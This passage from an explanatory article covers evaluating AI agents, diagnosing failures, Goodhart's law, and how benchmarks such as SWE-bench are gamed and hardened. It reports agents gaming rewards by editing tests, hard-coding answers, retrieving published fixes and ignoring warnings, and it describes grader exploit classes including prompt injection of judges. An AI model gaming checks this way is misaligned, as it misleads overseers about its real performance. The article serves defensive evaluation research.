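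SOAP still relied on some step labels, because Do and colleagues used labelled runs to choose its settings. The test sets were small, with 63 short logs and 29 long ones. For a single set of 29 logs, a result of 34.5% has a 95% interval of about 20% to 53%. SOAP is promising, but a developer should treat its answer as a place to start reading the log.

Another approach without step labels compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an action by how much more probable the training made it, and reports step-level accuracy close to that of a method trained specifically for the task.

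### Confirming the cause by rerunning

A plausible explanation of a failure may still be wrong. To test it, the developer restores the run to just before the suspected step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue. The developer also needs a control, in which the agent continues from the same point without the correction.

If the agent would succeed in 30% of reruns without the correction, a single success after the correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. Even if the correction did nothing, three attempts would produce at least one success 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

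The developer therefore reruns the kettle case ten times without the correction and ten times with it. The uncorrected reruns don't include the original run, which the developer chose because it failed. Suppose 3 of the 10 uncorrected reruns pass. The table shows p-values for three possible results with the correction, calculated with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

| Passes without correction | Passes with correction | p-value |
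|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |

A rise from 3 passes out of 10 to 6 is weak evidence that the correction helps, and even a rise to 8 narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold. A rise to 9 is good evidence, although the 95% interval for the improvement still runs from about 17 to 81 percentage points. Ten reruns are enough to detect only very large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 50%, the developer would need about 90 reruns of each kind.

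The test also requires the developer to be able to restore the environment at any step, which Yeh and colleagues consider impractical in most settings. The refund shop could restore a copy of its database and replay the simulated customer's messages, but it could not unsend a real email. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that current testing frameworks offer little support for replaying or controlling the random parts of a run.

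Correcting one run doesn't repair the agent. If the test confirms that misreading the order caused the failure, the developer might change the lookup tool to return the total paid, then test the new version on other orders.

### When several steps contributed

Who&When scores a method by its agreement with human labels, which works best when one step caused the failure. Suppose the refund agent gets the amount wrong at step 4 and chooses the wrong card at step 5. Ten reruns of each combination might give these results:

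| Steps corrected | Passes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 10 |
| Amount only | 1 of 10 |
| Card only | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 9 of 10 |

Neither correction is enough alone, so no step meets the strict definition of decisive. An annotator who has to choose one will probably pick step 4 because it came first, and the benchmark will mark a method wrong if it identifies the card error instead.

Yeh and colleagues avoid this by allowing a failure to have several contributing steps. A step counts if it was wrong given what came before, the agent did not correct it later, and it contributed to the failure. This definition fits compound failures better, but annotators still have to judge which steps contributed. They usually can't test the stricter definition either, because they have no perfect replacement for the step and no way to regenerate the rest of the run.

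High agreement between annotators shows that they read the logs in the same way, but they may all have missed the cause of the failure. Human labels are still a reasonable way to compare methods of finding the faulty step with little effort, especially when the benchmark accepts several steps as correct. Correcting a random sample of the labelled steps and measuring how often success improves would test the labels' accuracy better than agreement does. Developers mainly need a method that leads to effective repairs, and a suggestion one step away from the human label may do that just as well.

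### Long runs and lucky passes

A long run can be a sign of failure, but this depends on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones for two coding agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 of their agents. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

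An invented example shows how the direction can reverse:

| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 runs, averaging 22 steps | 2 runs, averaging 18 steps |
| Hard | 2 runs, averaging 62 steps | 8 runs, averaging 58 steps |
| All | 10 runs, averaging 30 steps | 10 runs, averaging 50 steps |

Failed runs are longer overall because most failures come from hard tasks, which take more steps. But on both easy and hard tasks, successful runs are longer than failed ones. Comparing runs on the same task doesn't control for differences between agents, so the extra steps may reflect how stronger agents work. The study has only one run per agent and task, so it can't show whether a particular agent should work longer on a particular task. A developer could find out by running the same agent several times on each task. Until then, stopping long runs early could cut off some that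 would have succeeded.

Successful runs need examination too. *AgentLens* scored 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified for how orderly they were and how closely they resembled other successful runs. It classified 10.7% of them as "lucky passes", and the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. In some lucky passes the agent repeated similar edits until one worked, and in others it never checked the result.

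The score doesn't measure luck directly. *AgentLens* describes 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid but unusual solutions, and another 41 as partial fixes that passed because the tests were incomplete, which makes those 41 grading errors. An agent that works clumsily but succeeds every time isn't lucky either. Repeating the task would show whether a success was a fluke.

Reading a random sample of successful runs also shows whether a suspected cause is specific to failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST labels to both successful and failed investigations by agents. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% of failures and 50% of successes with GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who read only the GPT-OSS failures would probably blame incorrect verification for nearly all of them and miss that the agent often succeeded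 despite it.

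## How a score rises without better work

An agent's score can rise because of a lucky pass, or because the agent, its training or its developers optimise for the score. During a run, an agent may look for a way to pass the check that takes less work than doing the task. Training that rewards passes makes any behaviour that led to a pass more likely, whether or not it completed the task. Developers choose which version, setting or run to report, and they tend to choose one that scored well.

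If the shop's grader checked only whether the refund ticket was closed, an agent could notice this and close tickets without issuing refunds. An agent that once did so by chance would do it more often after training on that grader. Even if the grader had no flaws, a developer could raise the score by running the evaluation ten times and publishing the best result.

### Why the winner's lead is partly luck

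A simple model covers all three:

score = true quality + error

True quality is what the evaluator wants to measure, and error is everything else that moves the score. Even if the errors average zero, the agent with the top score probably had a favourable one, because both quality and luck help an agent reach the top. If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution across the agents, then

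expected true lead = observed lead × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

The fraction of an agent's lead that is likely to be real equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for quality and 1.5 points for error. The fraction is then 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8, so an agent that scores 5 points above the average is probably about 4 points better than average. The same fraction applies to one agent's lead over another.

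This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call it regressional Goodhart and point out that no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because an evaluator who knows the variances of quality and error can shrink the lead accordingly. Repeated runs give the variance of the error, and subtracting that from the variance of the agents' scores gives the variance of quality.

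### The best of ten runs

When the candidates are ten runs of one agent, var(quality) is 0, so the fraction is 0 and the best run's whole lead is error. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The coding agent in the earlier example had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the best of ten runs would score on average 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points too high.

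| Runs to choose from | Average gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

If one agent is scored on the best of ten runs and an equally good rival on a single run, the first will score higher 10 times out of 11, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Even a rival that is truly 2 points better will lose slightly more than half the time.

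Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena became a public dispute in 2025. Chatbot Arena ranks chat models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It doesn't cover agents' work, but selective reporting can raise agents' scores in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold the scores of variants they did not release. To measure the effect of chance alone, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

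LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are consistent because the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits.

The size of the gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The gain would shrink gradually if the old votes still count. If a rating behaves roughly like an average, adding 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because most of the researchers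 work for Cohere, which submits models to the ranking that LMArena runs.

On a fixed benchmark, which receives no new votes, a developer who has picked the highest-scoring of several versions can remove the selection bias by running that version again and reporting only the new runs.

### When effort goes into the error

Luck averages out over repeated runs, but a flaw in the grader does not. If the grader checks that a ticket is closed but not that the payment was made, an agent that closes tickets without paying will pass every time. Its effort raises the error in its score instead of the quality of its work.

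The other variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish describe ways in which the link between score and goal can break. They often occur together.

| Variant | How the link breaks | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a lucky error | The best of ten runs |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Shorter conversations please customers until the agent starts cutting them off |
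| Causal | An action changes the score without changing the goal | Someone marks failed refunds as complete |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals responds to the metric | Staff who earn a bonus per refund encourage needless claims |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, raising the measure further can harm the goal.

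For example, suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 versions, with the standard deviations of 3 and 1.5 points used above. The winner will be about 6.7 points better than the average version. Now suppose one of the 100 exploits a flaw that adds 30 points to its score. That version will almost certainly win, and if the exploit is unrelated to quality, it can be expected to be only average. If the exploit takes effort away from the real work, the winner will be worse than average.

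### Whether a score can be gamed at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a score that stands in for the true goal. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

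where J is the expected total reward. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the score counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the score is hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't raise it by cleaning fewer rooms, as long as it either always or never cleans each room.

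Randomness removes this protection. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, for a score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the worse robot gets the higher score. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments, if the policies include every way of randomising between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. If there are only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Agents built on language models usually choose their words at random, so the first, less encouraging result is more relevant to them.

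By this standard, nearly every practical metric is hackable. That doesn't mean an agent will find the bad trade, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the newer definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the reference policy.

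This version is easier to apply because the shop can use its current agent as the reference and compare it with a copy tuned to raise the score. If the tuned copy scores higher but issues fewer correct refunds, the score is no longer a safe target.

### How often agents exploit a flaw

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by giving agents tasks they could not pass honestly. They altered the tests in SWE-bench and in LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the written instruction. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that required a different result for the same input. They told agents to follow the instruction, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any faulty test. Any pass meant that the agent had broken the instruction.

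On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks whose tests had one changed value and 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with a changed value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that handled the tested cases specially. The 54% is the clearest evidence of cheating, because no ordinary solution can satisfy contradictory tests. An agent could mistake a single changed value for a requirement that the instruction left out, and OpenAI's audits found many real tests that check such requirements.

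Cheating rates also depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model could hand off the task. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when told to pass all the tests, but in 1% when told to stop and report problems. On SWE-bench tasks, the stricter instruction lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand the task to a person lowered the rate further, to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

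An agent in ImpossibleBench can only cheat or fail, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts when they could do the work honestly. The tasks involve several steps of data processing, log analysis, program optimisation or file reconstruction. The environment contains weaknesses like those in real evaluations, such as answers stored in a neighbouring file or a checker that doesn't verify every step. Fixed rules flag a run if the logs show that the agent exploited a weakness. A manual check found real exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and in none of 50 unflagged runs.

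Thaman found that 13 models took shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When Thaman made the honest work harder without adding shortcuts, every model's rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%.

The smallest rates deserve little weight. Each model attempted ten instances of each type of task, with six steps per instance, plus 35 chains of linked tasks. That is at most 95 scored attempts per type, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least 1%. But the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on the four types, which cannot be simple shares of those attempts.

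### Training that rewards the score

Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a weakness in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a large gap on all four types of task.

We would expect this if reinforcement learning teaches agents to pass checks in any way they can. However, the two models differ in all of their later training, and Thaman presents the comparison as observational. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate either, since the two Claude models that scored 0% were also trained with it. A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the flaw in the reward, and compare the two versions on new tasks.

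### Shortcuts in the data

The weaknesses in both of these benchmarks lie in the tests, files or checks around the task. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put them in the data instead. Agents had to build a model that predicts a value or a label, and they could see its score on a public test set. A hidden test set showed whether the improvement was real. There were three types of task:

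- **Repeated sources:** many rows come from the same source, such as one device, so an agent can look up that source's average. The hidden set contains only new sources.
- **Near-duplicates:** the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, with the same answers. The hidden set has no such copies.
- **No signal:** the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent cannot beat 50% accuracy except by luck.

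Two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the tasks with no signal. In half the runs, the prompt warned against these kinds of shortcut, but the warning reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

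Some of the behaviour in the unwarned runs is arguably legitimate. A shop that predicts spending by its existing customers should use their past averages, and the basic instruction was to achieve the lowest error, with no warning that the sources would change. The 54.0% is better evidence that agents disregarded instructions, because those agents had been explicitly warned. The judges' verdicts seem reasonably stable, since the overall rate was 59.5% with a third judge from another developer.

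A low rate can also mean that an agent did little work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

### Why these rates do not carry over to ordinary tasks

The three benchmarks give agents different choices, which partly explains why their rates differ so much.

| Benchmark | Can honest work earn the best visible score? | What counts as gaming | Rate |
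|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | No, an honest agent always fails | Any pass | 1% to 76% for GPT-5, depending on the tasks |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Yes | Logged actions that match fixed rules | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| BaitBench | No, an honest agent scores lower | A verdict by model judges | 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents |

All of them measure what agents do when a shortcut is present. The rate on ordinary work also depends on how often one is:

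rate of gaming = share of tasks with a usable shortcut × share of those on which the agent uses it

If 5% of a company's tasks had a shortcut as tempting as BaitBench's, an agent that used it 57% of the time would game about 3% of all tasks. If every task had one, the agent would game 57% of them. The benchmarks don't measure how many of a company's tasks have such shortcuts, and how often an agent takes one depends on the shortcut and on how hard the task is to do honestly. When Thaman removed the weaknesses in the environment, the average rate of gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%.

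In trial runs, Prasad and colleagues first tested five agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents improve the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even when they told agents that funding depended on the results or set targets that no agent could reach. In a different project, they removed the rules that forbade particular cheats, and agents then cheated in four of five runs. These are very few runs, but the difference between settings is a reason not to treat 57.1% as the rate for automated research in general. The planted tasks are better suited to comparing agents, or the same agent under different instructions.

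### Retrieved answers

Some public benchmarks contain unintended shortcuts on a large share of their tasks. SWE-Bench Pro uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with web access can often find the fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measures how often this happens. Its author, Jain, works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Another model read 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which runs had passed. In 57% of them, it found that the agent had located the fix on the public web. In 9%, the agent had found it in the project's version history, which still contained later changes. Altogether, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix.

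Jain then removed the later history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Agent on SWE-Bench Pro | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Retrieved answers inflated the score by less than their share of successful runs suggests. Runs with a retrieved fix contributed about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points when restrictions made retrieval difficult. If the restrictions affected nothing else, the agent could solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without looking up the answer.

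The inflation was still large enough to change how models compared. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 beat the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open environment but lost to it by 4.5 points in the restricted one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0 in the restricted environment, so more than half of its apparent improvement depended on the open environment.

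Restricting access can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, so the fall in score doesn't measure copying alone. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to work without stopping. Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, although its model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

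Other groups have found the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes isolating the version history and blocking GitHub, where the original projects are stored. Poolside trains coding models, and its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* lists searching the version history among the exploits the company encountered.

Retrieving a fix can be legitimate. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug will normally use that fix, and an agent allowed to use the web may reasonably do the same. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of what an evaluation tests. But a company that wants an agent to fix new bugs in private code should use the restricted score, because those bugs have no published fix to find.

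## Testing and hardening a metric against gaming

Jain blocked the published fixes for SWE-Bench Pro only after agents had used them to raise their scores. Benchmark developers can look for such shortcuts before release. The table shows how the refund shop would do this.

| Step | In the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Map what the agent can read and change | The agent can close tickets, and the grader reads the ticket's status |
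| Separate the agent from the grader | Copy the payment records after the conversation and grade them on a machine the agent cannot reach |
| Withhold the answers | Keep the list of correct refunds out of every file and web page the agent can open |
| Attack | Tell another agent to earn passes without issuing correct refunds |
| Repair | Check the payment itself instead of the ticket's status |
| Confirm that honest work still passes | Regrade stored correct refunds, including one paid in two parts, and have a fresh agent handle the request honestly |
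| Repeat | Attack the repaired grader |

### Eight classes of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviews reported cases of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes.

| Flaw class | How it lets an agent pass | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can alter what the grader uses, because they share an environment | Run the grader elsewhere and copy over only the files the task asks for |
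| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online | Remove the answers from everything the agent can reach |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| Prompt injection | A model judge follows instructions in the agent's answer | Mark off the answer, strip out instructions, and compare the verdict with a fixed rule |
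| Weak string matching | A wrong answer happens to contain the expected word | Require a close match for short answers |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or an error in grading does not count as a failure | Put every task through the full check |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader reads a result that the agent could have written | Recompute the result outside the agent's environment |
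| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task does not need | Grant only what each task requires |

SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container as the agent's patch and accepts the results. It restores its own test files before grading but leaves in place any other files the agent added. Wang and colleagues showed that adding one nine-line file could make every test report a pass.

The Agent-Eval Checklist turns the eight classes into 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, handling of the agent's input, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. The seventh requires people to attack the whole evaluation before release. For each input the scorer reads, reviewers should ask "what if the agent controlled this?"

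### BenchJack

Answering 30 questions by hand for every benchmark and revision is slow, so Wang and colleagues automated the work. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to find where the grader handles data that an agent under test could influence. The coding agent then searches for the eight classes of flaw and writes an exploit intended to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary evaluation.

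BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks it audited, which together contain about 8,600 tasks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. AgentBench was the exception because its tasks are too varied for one exploit, but BenchJack still passed every task in its database section. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output were the most damaging flaws, each contributing to the main exploit on four benchmarks.

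BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how easy a benchmark is to game. The working exploits confirm the main flaws but not each of the 219. At least one exploit seems to stretch the rules, because on WebArena a stand-in model answered as both the agent and the judge, which an ordinary agent could not arrange.

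Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Their agents and graders share an environment, so blocking one exploit leaves the underlying weakness in place.

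Three rounds of attack and repair lowered the share of hackable tasks to under 10% on the four benchmarks with better designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro), and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits. It doesn't show that honest solutions still pass, because a grader that rejected every solution would also have no hackable tasks.

### Attacking without the grader's code

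*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) found a much lower rate on a different set of benchmarks. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. The models could not see the grader's code. They earned 4,848 passes, and a model judge classified 75% of these as cheating. On 409 tasks (22%), at least one model cheated successfully. The researchers manually checked the first 49 of these tasks and found no false alarms.

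On one task, the models found three unrelated ways to fake a working display, so blocking one would still have left the other two. Another task was to write a script that monitors disks. One agent's script ignored the diagnostic data and classified each disk by its file name. The grader accepted it because the test disks had names like "healthy" and "failing".

The 22% and BenchJack's near-100% measure different things. BenchJack read the grader's code and looked for one weakness that many tasks share, while the three models attacked each task separately and had to guess what the grader checked. The mix of tasks also differs, but a gap remains on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the models cheated on 47 of 89 tasks (53%) and BenchJack passed nearly all 89 tasks of what appears to be the same version.

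Zeng and colleagues also measured the effect of seeing the code directly. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, chosen partly because a weaker model could cheat on them, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 70% of attempts when it couldn't see the code and 99% when it could. Neither the 22% nor the near-100% figure measures how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to.

### Repairing the grader without rejecting honest work

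Zeng and colleagues' repair method first separates the agent's environment from the grader's. To do this, they run the reference solution in a disposable environment and record which files it changes. After that, the grader always runs in a fresh environment that receives only the agent's versions of those files.

A loop of attack and repair follows. An attacking model, which can read the grader's code, gets three attempts per round to earn a pass dishonestly. If it succeeds, a second model proposes a repair, which has to pass three checks:

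- A reviewing model confirms that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task.
- Every stored honest solution still passes.
- A fresh agent, given only the original instruction, can still solve the task.

The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna both attacked and repaired, and three stronger models then tested the result. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

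| Attempt by Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits but hardly hindered an attacker who could read the code. The loop helped against that attacker, though Opus 5 still cheated at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without separation, attacks based on published exploits still succeeded 82% of the time, which is a good reason to separate first.

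The loop needed the checks on repairs. Without them, it produced graders that looked slightly safer, as informed cheating fell to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest work passed. Yin and colleagues found an extreme case among the graders that models wrote from scratch. On tasks judged by the state of an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions.

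Replaying stored solutions isn't enough either. On an image classification task, a repair passed all 11 stored solutions, but a fresh agent then wrote an honest solution that needed a file the grader no longer received. The repairing model made the file available to the grader again and kept the new protection.

Hardening lowered the success rate of honest runs more on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks. The rate fell from 94.2% to 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5, and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sol's lead over Gemini grew from 1.7 points to 5.8, so hardening a benchmark can change how models compare. Some of the lost passes may have been bad work that the old grader accepted, since nobody checked the honest runs beyond the grader's result. A benchmark's owner should give a hardened version a new name and rerun the older agents on it.

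The loop is cheap compared with engineers' time. Zeng and colleagues estimate that model calls cost $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. These estimates leave out some calls, such as those to the judge. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit their tasks.

### Withheld checks and the score gap

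Developers can raise a score by tuning an agent to the visible tasks, without exploiting any security flaw. A withheld check is a test of the outcome that neither the agent nor its developer can see or tune against.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use withheld checks to measure gaming on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. The withheld tests combine those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a withheld test does both in one query. The measure is

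gap = visible pass rate − withheld pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Anthropic's Claude Code had average gaps of 43 to 48 points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together. The gaps were larger for longer programs and weaker models, as we would also expect if ordinary bugs caused them. A positive gap is good evidence that the visible score overstates quality, but weaker evidence of cheating.

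*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked this by reading solutions. It gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly specified programming problems and withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests. Its percentages imply that nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Four were honest attempts that each failed only one withheld test, three used rules of thumb that work only for some inputs, and two had the test answers written into the code. Another three rule-of-thumb solutions passed every test, including the withheld ones.

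To separate tuning from ordinary difficulty, a developer can compare the gap before and after tuning. Suppose the refund shop has 200 visible and 200 withheld requests:

| | Visible | Withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| After tuning | 92% | 70% | 22 points |

The withheld requests were harder from the start, which explains the first 6 points of the gap between the two scores. Tuning raised the visible score by 22 points and the withheld score by 6, so 16 points of the gain didn't carry over to the withheld requests. With sets of this size, the 95% margin on the 16 points is about ±12, even if we ignore the pairing.

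Withheld tasks lose their value as developers learn from the scores, so evaluators need to replace them. One option is to generate new tasks from a template, with new names, amounts and starting databases. Evaluators still have to keep the answers hidden. NetArena generates tasks about computer networks, but Wang and colleagues found 5,000 of its questions with their answers in its public code repository. New tasks can also be easier or harder than the old ones, so evaluators who want to compare scores across sets should run at least one unchanged agent on both.

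### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

A leaderboard that scores every submission gradually reveals its withheld answers, even if it publishes only a total score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this for competitions in which participants predict yes-or-no labels. A participant submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. With k submissions and n labels, the combined guess's score rises above 50% in proportion to √(k/n). For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, a normal approximation gives a score of about 61%, although the participant would still get 50% on new labels.

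Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limits how often participants can submit and bases the final ranking on a second set of labels. These measures protect the final ranking, but the public scores can still be too high during the competition.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule limits what each submission reveals. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's best published score by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old score again. With a margin of 2 points, a series of submissions would look like this:

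| Submission | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 62% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 62% |

The participant can't tell whether submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1 or much worse, so small random differences are no help in choosing the next version. The published score can also rise only about 50 times in total. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most proportional to

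(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 labels, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises this limit by about 11%. Under the random-guess attack on an ordinary leaderboard, the error grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, and √k increases tenfold over the same range.

Another version of the rule sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the per-example differences between the new submission and the previous best. If two agents get different results on 20% of 500 tasks, the margin is about 2 points. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking barely changed. Participants had done little overfitting there, so the test shows that the rule does little harm to an honest competition, while the evidence that it prevents gaming comes from Blum and Hardt's simulated attack.

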